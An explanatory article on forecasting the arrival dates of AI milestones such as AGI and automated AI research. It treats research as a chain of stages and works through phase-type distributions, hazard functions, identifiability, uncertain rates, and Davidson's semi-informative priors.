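# Modelling the time to an AI milestone as a chain of research stages, and what data can and cannot identify

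## Forecasting a date as the end of a chain of stages

An AI milestone is a defined AI capability whose arrival date someone wants to forecast, such as writing all of a company's software or outperforming human professionals across office work. These dates affect how long governments and developers have to prepare. Some forecasters ask experts, some extend a trend line, and some divide the remaining research into stages that must happen in order and estimate how long each will take. This last group treats research as a chain of stages of uncertain length, with the milestone arriving when the final stage ends.

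Whatever the method, a proper forecast gives a probability for each date. The single year in a headline is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. The full forecast also includes an earlier year with a 25% chance, a later one with a 75% chance, and often some chance that the milestone is never reached. Two people can agree on a median of 2050 but disagree widely about the chance of reaching the milestone by 2030, and that disagreement matters more to anyone planning for the next few years.

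### Which milestone?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

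The 2050 date is the median only for the 80% of cases where AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%. That chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches one half only in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly.

Six months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave dates that were decades earlier. They write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and all of them now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually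 all tasks, arrives before 2028.

The two groups are forecasting different things. That may explain much of the gap for the Superhuman AI Researcher, because a machine could take over AI research years before it could do the work of every accountant and lawyer at a tolerable price. It explains much less for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which sets a higher bar for skill than the institute does, since it refers to top experts and not to the 90th percentile. The institute also requires a price cap, a commercial release and the agreement of a panel, all of which could push its date back, but hardly by decades. The AI Futures forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and the institute's panel answered months before the evidence that changed the AI Futures forecast. After allowing for all these differences, a real disagreement about the speed of research remains.

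Comparisons within one group need the same care. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave medians of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland) for an "Automated Coder", defined as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's 2027 date from November is for a different milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes after the Automated Coder in the group's scheme. The gap of about a year between that date and his mid-2028 median from April therefore doesn't measure how far his forecast moved. The like-for-like figure is from August, when, as Lifland and colleagues report, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

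AI Impacts, a research group, has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. As Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports, the latest round, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, put the 50% date at 2042 for machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2098. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a 56-year gap is very odd, and AI Impacts says it isn't clear why it is so large. The group's earlier analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, merges the two questions into a single estimate, partly because the task figures had received far more press than the occupation figures. Merging prevents this selective quotation, but it produces a date for an event that no respondent was asked about.

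Forecasters who agree on the milestone also disagree on the date. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a blog post responding to the November update, Zvi puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Stage, rate, survival and hazard

A *stage* is one step of research that must finish before the next can begin or the milestone can arrive. Its *rate* is the chance per unit of time that it ends, once it is under way. If a milestone needs two stages, each with a constant rate of 0.5 per year, the current stage has about a 4% chance of ending in any month, and each stage lasts two years on average (one divided by 0.5). The numbers in this and all later worked examples illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts.

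Two more quantities describe the chain as a whole. The *survival function* is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by a given time. The *hazard* is the chance per unit of time that it arrives now, given that it has not arrived yet. For the two-stage chain they run as follows:

| Years from the start | Survival | Chance that stage two is under way, if the milestone has not arrived | Hazard per year |
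|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 91% | 33% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 74% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 41% | 67% | 0.33 |
| 8 | 9% | 80% | 0.40 |

In this example, the hazard rises even though the rates stay constant. The milestone can arrive only from stage two, so the hazard is 0.5 times the chance that stage two has begun, and that chance grows as the wait gets longer. Mathematicians call the distribution of arrival times from such a chain a phase-type distribution.

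A published forecast implies a survival function. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Brendan Halstead put the chance of an Automated Coder at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, so survival is 40% at the first date and 20% at the second. The average hazard is about 0.27 per year from August 2026 to January 2030, and about 0.14 per year over the next five years, when survival halves. Halstead's hazard therefore falls over time, while the hazard in the table rises. A short chain with known rates doesn't have a falling hazard, and the reason for the difference is explained below.

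### Why think in stages at all?

Forecasters divide the path to an AI milestone into stages mostly because research has prerequisites. Nobody can test a training method before somebody writes the code for it, and an AI presumably has to be able to carry out experiments before it can run a research programme. A forecaster who asks only "when will AI replace human researchers?" has little to base an answer on. It is a bit easier to estimate separately how long full automation of coding will take and how long it will then take to get from there to good research judgement.

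The other attraction is that people can observe when some of the prerequisites are met. Two years into the earlier two-stage chain, with no milestone yet, a forecaster who cannot see inside the process has to give equal odds to stage one and stage two, and should expect to wait another three years on average. The expected wait drops to two years if she can see that stage one is over, and rises to four if she can see that it isn't.

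Forecasters can sometimes measure progress within a stage as well. In the August update of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI made software engineers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On these figures, the excess would grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. All three inputs are judgement calls, and the staff surveys that partly inform them may well overstate how much the tools help. Still, new evidence can show such an estimate to be wrong well before the milestone is due.

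But nobody has the list of stages. The group's own model simulates the growth of AI capability many times with different settings, and milestones occur in order along each simulated path rather than after a chain of random waits. Halstead remarks in the same update that real AI research has many more steps and interacting stages than the model contains. For example, the model had left out the time it takes to retrain an AI system with newly discovered algorithms, an omission that had only recently been noticed. To allow for other such omissions, he gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a six-month minimum between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

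### Luck and ignorance

The omitted retraining time and the ordinary luck of research make a date uncertain in different ways. If history were rerun many times from today, a key experiment would work at the first attempt in some runs and only after three years of failures in others. This chance variation remains even for a forecaster who knows everything about how the process works. In the two-stage example, someone certain that both rates were 0.5 would still have to allow a 26% chance of arrival within two years and a 9% chance of a wait longer than eight.

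Uncertainty about the process comes from the forecaster not knowing facts that are the same in all thousand runs, such as the number of stages and their rates. More evidence can shrink this uncertainty and can also shift a forecast by a large amount very quickly.

Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single influence on their November update was a measurement of speed. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and estimated that it was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI itself accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. When they kept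 only the simulated histories that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Outsiders mostly can't tell how solid the measurement is, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). On the other side, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI, that systems manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark-based forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. Anyone estimating a rate for a stage has to take a side in that dispute or assign some probability to each.

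Spreading the bets could also explain why Halstead's hazard falls. The model's figures for the Automated Coder were 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, and he lowered them because they felt too confident. If there is still no Automated Coder in January 2030, the reason may be bad luck, or the research may have been slower or had more steps than the model allowed. The second explanation becomes more believable the longer the wait, so a forecaster who takes it seriously will put a lower probability on the Automated Coder arriving in each following year.

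### Two legs and one total

Because the rates and the number of stages matter this much, it would be useful to estimate them from data. This is possible only with some kinds of data, as the example of an ordinary commute shows.

A woman walks to the station, takes a train to work, and tells a colleague only that the trip took 50 minutes. He can't work out how long the walk took, since it could have been 10 minutes with 40 on the train, or 20 with 30. A thousand more totals wouldn't settle it, because they would be the same if every walk were five minutes longer and every train ride five minutes shorter. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the stated kind would determine it uniquely. Door-to-door totals identify the average length of the whole trip, but not of the walk. To find that, he needs a different kind of data, such as the time she reaches the platform.

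Suppose she starts noting that time, but on only three days, and errands on the way make the walk vary by about 15 minutes from day to day. The average walk is now identifiable, because data from enough days would determine it. A quantity is *practically identifiable* if the available data determine it to a useful precision. The average walk does not yet meet that standard, because three days leave a typical error of almost nine minutes. A hundred days would reduce it to a minute and a half.

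AI forecasters have less to work with than the colleague. A milestone is reached for the first time only once, and these haven't been reached yet, so forecasters don't have even one completed trip to learn from. They know that the milestone hasn't happened yet, and they have some partial readings of progress and experts' opinions about the total time. The expert panel's answers on AGI consist of one overall probability and three dates, all about the end of the chain. Very different chains can fit numbers like those, and some chains match each other's probabilities for every date.

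It isn't obvious how much it matters that the data can't single out one chain. A planner who only wants the chance of arrival by 2035 gets the same answer from any two chains with the same survival function, and may not care which of them is real. But a research funder deciding which stage to speed up needs to know about the individual stages, as does a forecaster who has just watched one stage end and wants to know how long is left.

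## How a chain of stages produces a distribution of dates

To turn a list of stages into a probability for every date, a forecaster has to assume how the length of each stage varies. The simplest assumption is that each stage has a constant rate of completion, which leads to a family called phase-type distributions. *A Review on Phase-Type Distributions and Their Use in Risk Theory* (Bladt, 2005) traces this family back to a 1909 paper by Erlang. Most of the early applications were to queues.

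One example will do for the whole family. A milestone needs three stages, with mean lengths of 2, 3 and 5 years. They might be the automation of coding, then of choosing experiments, then of running whole research programmes, but the labels make no difference to the arithmetic. The forecaster knows all three means exactly, and a slow first stage tells her nothing about the second. (Uncertain or linked rates change the results a good deal, and the next section deals with them.)

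### One stage

Suppose the forecaster ignores the stages and treats the whole path as a single wait with a constant rate and a mean of 10 years. The rate is 0.1 per year and the wait has an *exponential distribution*. If T is the time to the milestone, the survival function is

P(T > t) = e^(−0.1t)

or "the probability that T is greater than t equals e to the minus 0.1 t", where e is about 2.718. At three years this is e^(−0.3), or 74%, so there is a 26% chance that the milestone has arrived. At 20 years it is e^(−2), which leaves a 14% chance of still waiting.

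The lecture chapter *Basic concepts from probability theory* states that an exponential wait is memoryless, meaning that if the wait isn't over by some time, the remaining wait has the same distribution as the whole wait had at the start. If the mean wait is 10 years, someone who has already waited 20 should expect to wait another 10. The standard deviation of an exponential wait equals its mean, so its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is 1, a useful benchmark for other distributions.

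The first year is the most likely, with a 9.5% chance, and each later year is less likely than the one before. That is a strange distribution for a milestone that needs three things to happen in order.

### Equal stages

If the same ten years consist of several independent stages with equal rates, the total has an *Erlang distribution*. Its survival function comes from counting. Imagine that stages went on ending for ever at a rate μ ("mu"). The number that had ended by time t would follow the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of random events, and the milestone is still to come as long as that number is smaller than the number of stages needed. For three stages,

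P(T > t) = e^(−μt) × [1 + μt + (μt)²/2]

The terms in the bracket correspond to zero, one and two finished stages. If the three stages take 10 years in total on average, μ is 0.3 per year. At three years μt is 0.9, so the probability that the milestone has not yet arrived is 0.407 × 2.305, or 0.937. The chance of arrival within three years is therefore about 6%, compared with 26% for a single stage with the same mean.

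| Equal stages (total mean 10 years) | Standard deviation, years | Chance of arrival within 3 years | Chance of still waiting after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 14% |
| 2 | 7.1 | 12% | 9% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6% | 6% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.1% | 0.5% |

The spread shrinks with more stages because slow stages and quick ones partly cancel out. For k stages, the coefficient of variation is one divided by the square root of k, so dividing the same ten years into 100 stages would give a standard deviation of one year. A forecaster can therefore get a more confident forecast by using finer stages, without having learned anything. That confidence is justified only if the stages are separate and their durations are independent.

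### Stages of 2, 3 and 5 years

Real stages are unlikely to be equally long. When each has its own rate, the total time has a *hypoexponential distribution*. If three stages have means of 2, 3 and 5 years, the mean total is 10 years. An exponential stage has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) are 4, 9 and 25. Because the stages are independent, the total variance is the sum of these, 38, and the standard deviation is about 6.2 years. The coefficient of variation is 0.62, a little above the 0.58 for three equal stages, because the five-year stage contributes most of the variance and the other two offset less of its variation.

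For the probabilities, Bibinger (2013), in *Notes on the sum and maximum of independent exponentially distributed random variables*, derives a formula that combines the separate exponential curves with fixed weights. To find the weight of a stage, take each of the other stages in turn, divide the first stage's mean by the difference between its mean and the other's, and multiply the results:

- 2-year stage: 2/(2−3) × 2/(2−5) = 4/3
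- 3-year stage: 3/(3−2) × 3/(3−5) = −9/2
- 5-year stage: 5/(5−2) × 5/(5−3) = 25/6

The weights sum to one, and the survival function is

P(T > t) = (4/3)e^(−t/2) − (9/2)e^(−t/3) + (25/6)e^(−t/5)

At three years the terms are 0.298, −1.655 and 2.287, which add up to 0.929. The chance of finishing within three years is therefore about 7%, compared with 26% for the single exponential stage with the same mean. At 20 years the first two terms are close to zero and the total is 0.071, so the chance of still waiting is about 7%, compared with 14% for the single stage.

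The three weights can't be the probabilities of different scenarios, because one of them is negative. The formula also fails when two stages have exactly the same mean, because it then divides by zero. The distribution is still valid in that case. Bibinger shows that as two stages' rates approach each other, the curve for the stages' total duration converges smoothly to the Erlang curve.

Many forecasters skip the stages and use a *gamma distribution*, which is an Erlang whose number of stages can be any positive number, not just a whole one. Hurtado and Richards (2020), in *Building Mean Field State Transition Models Using The Generalized Linear Chain Trick*, show that the number of stages in an Erlang equals the square of the mean divided by the variance. For the example, this gives 100/38, or about 2.6, which is not a count of anything in the chain. A gamma distribution with this value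 and the chain's mean also has the chain's standard deviation. It gives an 8% chance of arrival within three years and a 7% chance of waiting more than 20, which are close to the chain's own probabilities but not identical.

### The rising hazard

For the single exponential stage the hazard is 0.1 per year for ever. The chain behaves very differently:

| Years from the start | Survival | Chance that stage three is under way, if the milestone has not arrived | Hazard per year |
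|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 6% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 93% | 29% | 0.06 |
| 5 | 79% | 49% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 41% | 77% | 0.15 |
| 20 | 7% | 95% | 0.19 |
| 30 | 1% | 99% | 0.20 |

The hazard starts at zero because all three stages must finish before the milestone can arrive, and even one is unlikely to finish in the first few months. The chance of arrival in the first year is 0.4%, compared with 9.5% for the single stage. As in the earlier two-stage chain, the hazard then climbs towards the rate of the last stage, which is 0.2 here.

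The ceiling on the hazard also follows from the survival function. The terms for the two-year and three-year stages decay faster than the term for the five-year stage, so after a long wait survival is nearly equal to (25/6)e^(−t/5), and a curve of that form has a constant hazard of one fifth per year. In a straight chain the ceiling is always the rate of the slowest stage, even when that stage comes first, because the order of the stages doesn't affect the sum of their durations.

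A forecaster can check whether a survival curve has a rising hazard by taking the negative of its natural logarithm, which is the *cumulative hazard*. *A shiny app for modeling the lifetime in primary breast cancer patients* (2024) explains that the cumulative hazard grows in a straight line if the hazard is constant, faster than that if the hazard is rising, and more slowly if it is falling. In the example, the cumulative hazard grows by 0.89 in the first ten years and by 1.76 in the next ten, whereas the single exponential stage would add exactly 1 in each decade.

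### Alternative routes and shortcuts

So far every history has passed through the same stages. Research might instead take one of several routes, without anybody knowing at the start which it will be. Suppose there is an even chance that the field is on a fast route, a single exponential stage with a mean of 3 years, or on a slow one with a mean of 17. The overall mean is still 10 years. The total now has a *hyperexponential distribution*, and its survival function is just the average of the two separate ones:

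P(T > t) = ½e^(−t/3) + ½e^(−t/17)

Both weights are positive this time, and they are the probabilities of two scenarios. The chance of arrival within three years is 40% and the chance of waiting more than 20 years is 15%, both higher than for the single exponential stage. The standard deviation is 14 years. The prefixes "hypo" and "hyper" refer to the coefficient of variation, which is below 1 for a hypoexponential distribution and above 1 for a hyperexponential one.

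The hazard also falls instead of rising, from 0.20 per year at the start towards 0.06, because the longer the field goes without reaching the milestone, the more likely it is to have been on the slow route all along. After ten years without the milestone, that probability is 94%. The same effect may explain Halstead's falling hazard.

A *Coxian distribution*, named after the statistician David Cox, keeps the stages in order but lets the process end early. If the second stage in the example has a 30% chance of delivering the milestone directly, making the third stage unnecessary, the mean falls from 10 years to 2 + 3 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5. The chance of arrival within three years more than doubles, from 7% to 15%, while the chance of waiting more than 20 years falls only from 7% to 5%. Shortcuts matter most for the early dates because they sometimes remove the longest stage.

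The shortcut can be described in two equivalent ways. In the first, the stage ends and the next step is then chosen at random with fixed probabilities. In the second, two exits compete while the stage is under way, with a rate of 0.1 per year to the milestone and 0.233 to stage three. The descriptions are equivalent because, as *On the Non-uniqueness of Representations of Coxian Phase-Type Distributions* (2019) explains, the time spent in a stage with two competing exits is the shorter of two exponential waits, which is also exponential, with a rate equal to the sum of the two rates. Here the sum is 0.333, so the second stage still lasts three years on average.

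### The general phase-type distribution

All of these are special cases of the *phase-type distribution*, which is the distribution of the time a finite chain of exponential stages takes to reach its end, whatever branches, skips and returns it contains. A list of starting probabilities and a table of transition rates describe the chain.

The list, α ("alpha"), holds the probability of starting in each stage. The example always starts in stage one, so α = (1, 0, 0). The table, a matrix called S, holds the yearly rates among the unfinished stages:

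| From | To stage 1 | To stage 2 | To stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stage 2 | 0 | −0.333 | 0.333 |
| Stage 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |

Each entry off the diagonal is the rate of moving from the row's stage to the column's stage. Each entry on the diagonal is the total rate of leaving that stage, with a minus sign. The first two rows sum to zero, because everything that leaves those stages goes to another unfinished stage. The third row sums to −0.2, and the missing 0.2 is the rate at which stage three ends in the milestone. The survival function is

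P(T > t) = α exp(St) 1

which reads "alpha, times the exponential of S t, times one". The last symbol stands for a column of ones, and its job is to add things up. The exponential of a matrix is the same endless sum that defines the ordinary exponential, I + St + (St)²/2 + (St)³/6 and so on, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Bladt's short proof of the formula starts with the entries of exp(St). Each entry is the probability that a process that began in the row's stage is in the column's stage at time t. Multiplying by α on the left weights the rows by the starting probabilities. Multiplying by the ones on the right adds up the probabilities of being in each unfinished stage, which gives the probability of not having reached the milestone. At three years, the probabilities of being in stages one, two and three are 0.223, 0.434 and 0.271. They add up to about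 0.93, the same result as the weighted sum of exponentials.

The mean has an equally compact formula:

E(T) = −α S⁻¹ 1

or "minus alpha, times S inverse, times one". S⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes multiplication by S. The formula looks opaque until one knows what the entries of −S⁻¹ are, and *Joint discrete and continuous matrix distribution modelling* (2022) supplies the interpretation: each is the average total time spent in the column's stage by a process that starts in the row's stage. For the example the rows are (2, 3, 5), (0, 3, 5) and (0, 0, 5). The starting list picks out the first row and the ones add it up to 10 years. Someone who learned that stage one had just ended would use the second row and get 8.

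The same matrix also gives the variance. The average of T² is 2αS⁻²1 = 138, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves 38, as found earlier.

### Setbacks, dead ends and parallel work

For a straight chain, simple addition gives the same numbers as the matrix with less work. The matrix is much more useful once the research can go wrong.

Some failures send the work back to an earlier stage. Suppose 20% of attempts at stage three show that stage two has to be redone. Stage three's leaving rate is 0.2, so the third row of S gets 20% of that, 0.04, in the stage-two column, and the rate of reaching the milestone falls to 0.16. Technion's lecture notes on call centres and other services, *Modelling and Design of Service-Time; Phase-Type Distributions* (1997), handle such loops by counting expected visits. Here the work passes through stages two and three 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times on average,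 so the mean rises to 2 + 1.25 × 8 = 12 years.

The effect on the late dates is larger than you would expect from the extra two years. The chance of waiting more than 20 years doubles from 7% to 14%, while the chance of arrival within three years falls only from 7% to 6%. *Identifying Markov chain models from time-to-event data* (Radulescu, Grigoriev and colleagues, 2024) shows that the survival function of almost any finite chain is a weighted sum of exponentials, whose decay rates depend on the whole matrix. With the setback added, the hazard rises towards a new ceiling, the slowest of these decay rates, which is 0.133 per year and lower than the rate of any single stage.

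Other failures are final. If 10% of attempts at stage three show that the whole approach is a dead end and nobody has another, the chain needs a fourth state that it can never leave, which adds a row of zeros to the matrix. Survival then levels off at 10%, and the chance of not having reached the milestone after 20 years is 16%. The mean wait is no longer finite, and the formula for it fails because a matrix with a row of zeros has no inverse. *Cure models* (2026) uses the same method for populations in which some people are immune to the event under study, and forecasters who think a milestone may never arrive can use it too.

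Parallel work can shorten the wait or lengthen it, depending on what has to finish. Take the three pieces of work from the example and start them all on the same day:

- If any one of them is enough for the milestone, the rates add up to 1.033 per year and the mean wait is just under one year.
- If all three are necessary, the wait is as long as the slowest piece, and its mean is about 6.5 years.
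- In sequence, they take 10 years on average.

When several exponential waits run at once, the time until the first one ends is also exponential. The time until the last one ends is not exponential, but it is still phase-type, with one state for every combination of unfinished waits. Three waits need seven states and ten need 1,023, so the matrix soon becomes large. *Markov and Markov-Regenerative pert Networks* applies this to entire project plans, in which some tasks wait for others and the rest run side by side. Its matrices have only zeros below the diagonal because finished tasks in these plans stay finished.

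Running necessary work in parallel saves less time than one might hope. If ten pieces of work each take 5 years on average, the milestone would take 14.6 years on average, because at least one piece is likely to take much longer than its mean.

### No memory and constant rates

Everything above assumes that the time already spent in a stage doesn't help predict the time remaining, and that the rate of completing the stage stays the same from year to year. If both assumptions hold, stage lengths must be exponentially distributed, as *Continuous scaled phase-type distributions* (2021) points out.

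Lack of memory is a fair description of waiting for one lucky idea, but a poor one of building a data centre or working through a long list of experiments, where four years of effort ought to bring the end closer. The evidence is mixed even for routine human work. The Technion notes report that the length of service tasks usually looks either exponential or lognormal (a skewed shape with few very short times), and they attribute the exponential assumption to "Empirical + wishful thinking". Records of real calls were available to check that assumption, but forecasters have no such records for the stages of AI research.

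A standard way to model a stage that isn't memoryless is to split it into several memoryless sub-stages in a row. The time already spent in the stage then matters, because the longer it has lasted, the more likely it is that some sub-stages are over. The sub-stages don't have to correspond to anything in the world. Hurtado and Richards describe this method for models in biology, where young predators take time to mature and shouldn't become adults the day after they are born.

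Splitting the example's five-year stage into five consecutive sub-stages averaging one year each leaves the mean of the whole chain at 10 years but reduces the standard deviation from 6.2 to 4.2 years. The chance of arrival within three years falls from 7% to just under 1%, and the chance of waiting more than 20 years falls from 7% to 3%. After four years in that stage, the expected remaining time in it is 2.2 years instead of 5. Consecutive sub-stages can only represent this kind of memory, where the expected remaining time falls as time passes. If a stage that has already taken a long time is probably a hard one with much longer to go, the modeller needs alternative routes inside the stage, as in the hyperexponential case.

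The need for sub-stages also means that a forecaster can't redraw the boundaries between stages and keep the exponential assumption. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* about their own model, in which AI improves through discrete ideas that arrive at a rate growing with progress. The wait for each idea is exponential, but the total wait for several ideas generally isn't. In the example, the first two stages together last five years on average, like the third, but their combined standard deviation is 3.6 years. An exponential stage with the same mean would have a standard deviation of 5 years.

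The assumption of constant rates is easier to relax, provided the rates change on dates fixed in advance. *An approach to non-homogenous phase-type distributions through multiple cut-points* (2025) uses one matrix up to the date of the change and another after it, and multiplies the two matrix exponentials. If S₁ applies for the first a years and S₂ from then on, survival at any later time t is α exp(S₁a) exp(S₂(t − a)) 1.

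If a surge in funding doubles every rate in the example after five years, the next 15 years are equivalent to 30 at the original rates, and the chance that the milestone has not arrived after 20 years falls from 7% to 0.4%. If a slowdown halves the rates at that point instead, the chance rises to 27%. The chance of arrival within three years stays at 7% in both cases, because the rates have not yet changed.

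## Uncertain and linked stage lengths

Forecasters of AI research have to guess the mean length of each stage, and whatever delays one stage, such as a shortage of chips, will probably delay the next one as well. The three-stage example assumed known means and independent stages. Allowing for uncertain means and shared delays can change the probabilities more than adding or removing a stage does.

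### One stage with an unknown rate

A forecaster may not know the constant rate λ ("lambda") at which a single stage ends. She can describe her uncertainty with a gamma distribution, this time over possible rates instead of possible dates. With parameters *a* and *b*, it gives each rate a weight proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), and the average rate is *a*/*b*. Her starting knowledge is roughly that of someone who has seen *a* arrivals in *b* years.

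Now t years go by without the milestone. If the true rate is λ, the chance of that is e^(−λt), so by Bayes' rule she multiplies the weight on each rate by e^(−λt). The result is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−(b+t)λ), which is another gamma distribution with b + t in place of b. Its average is the hazard:

hazard = a/(b + t)

With a = 2 and b = 10 years, the average wait is b/(a − 1) = 10 years, the same as in the earlier examples. The hazard is 0.20 per year at the start, 0.10 after 10 years and 0.05 after 30. It falls even though the rate is constant, because a long wait is evidence that the rate is low, just as it was evidence for the slow route in the hyperexponential example.

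Uncertainty about the rate makes both early and very late dates more likely. The chance of arrival within three years is 41%, compared with 26% when the rate is known to be 0.1, and the chance of waiting more than 50 years is 2.8% instead of 0.7%. After t years of waiting, the expected remaining wait is 10 + t years, so after ten years it is 20 years.

The hazard falls more slowly when the forecaster is more certain of the rate to begin with. If a is 200 and b is 1,000, the average rate is again 0.2, but she is nearly certain of it, and after 30 years of waiting the hazard has fallen only to 0.19.

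### Two stages with the same unknown rate

Suppose the milestone needs two stages, both with the same unknown rate λ. If λ were known, survival would be (1 + λt)e^(−λt), and the probability of arrival per year at time t would be λ²t e^(−λt). The forecaster averages both over the gamma distribution and divides the second by the first. The average of e^(−λt) is (b/(b + t))^a. Including a factor of λ multiplies that average by a/(b + t), and including a second one multiplies it by (a + 1)/(b + t). After cancelling, this leaves

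hazard = a(a + 1)t / [(b + t)(b + (a + 1)t)]

The table again uses a = 2 and b = 10 for the unknown rates. The last column has two stages with a known rate of 0.2, the mean of that gamma distribution.

| Years from the start | One stage, unknown rate | Two stages, unknown rate | Two stages, known rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.182 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
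| 10 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| 30 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.171 |
| 60 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.185 |

With two stages and an unknown rate, the hazard rises at first, as in the earlier chains, and peaks near 0.08 per year after about six years. It then falls, reaching 0.045 by year 30, because the growing probability that the rate is low outweighs the growing probability that stage two is under way. After a very long wait, the hazard is close to a/t, which depends on how uncertain the rate was at the start but not on the number of stages.

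We therefore can't tell from the shape of the hazard whether there are stages. As the table shows, the hazard can fall with two stages or ten, and it can rise with only one if that stage's rate grows with its funding. If the known rate of a single stage followed the third column of the table from year to year, the distribution of dates would be exactly that of the two-stage chain.

A shared unknown rate also makes the end of a stage more informative. If stage one ends after t₁ years, the expected length of stage two is (b + t₁)/a. That is 6 years if stage one took 2 years, and 20 years if it took 30.

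### The same problem in unemployment records

Economists ran into this problem when they studied how long people stay out of work. The longer someone has been unemployed, the lower their chance of finding a job in the next month. One explanation is that being unemployed lowers that chance, because skills fade and employers get suspicious. The other is that people who find jobs easily leave unemployment first.

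Suppose half of a group has a 50% chance of finding work each month and the other half has a 10% chance. In the first month, 30% of the group find work. Among those still looking after six months, only 11% find work in the next month, because almost everyone left is from the second half, although nobody's chances have changed.

In *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, Elbers and Ridder (1982) showed that durations alone can't separate the two explanations. Their method also needs an observed characteristic that multiplies the rate of everyone who has it by the same factor, such as a training course that doubles it. If people are otherwise alike and time lowers everyone's chances, trained people keep finding jobs at twice the rate of untrained people. If the decline comes from hidden differences, the trained group loses its quick finders sooner and its advantage shrinks. With gamma-distributed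 rates, a = 2 and b = 10 months, the ratio between the two groups' rates falls from 2 at the start to 1.33 after 10 months and 1.14 after 30.

This works only if the factor is fixed and the hidden differences are unrelated to who took the course. Heckman and Singer (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models for Duration Data*, showed that results could also change a good deal with the distribution the researcher assumed for the hidden differences. They suggested replacing the assumed distribution with a small number of types of people, estimated from the data.

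Labour economists can compare thousands of completed spells between trained and untrained people. A forecaster of an AI milestone has only one spell, which hasn't ended, so she has no groups to compare and has to decide in advance how much of her uncertainty is about the rate.

### A forecast built on the falling hazard

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, makes that decision openly. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year the Dartmouth workshop founded the field, and has since learned only how much effort went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what this person should believe about AGI, which he defines as software that can do almost every kind of mental work as well as any person, at no greater cost.

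Each year counts as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. A beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown probability, describes the uncertainty. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is

α/(α + β + n)

This is the yearly version of a/(b + t), with α in place of a and α + β in place of b. Davidson calls α the number of "virtual successes" and β the number of "virtual failures", as if the forecaster had seen them before the first real trial. The starting chance of success is α/(α + β). For a given starting chance, a larger α makes the chance fall more slowly after failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with a starting chance of 1 in 100. After 100 failures, the chance drops to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

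Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such problems, sets α and β to one. After 64 years without success, it gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. It also implies that research starting in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson rejects the rule because of these high early chances, and sets the starting chance by comparison with other technologies.

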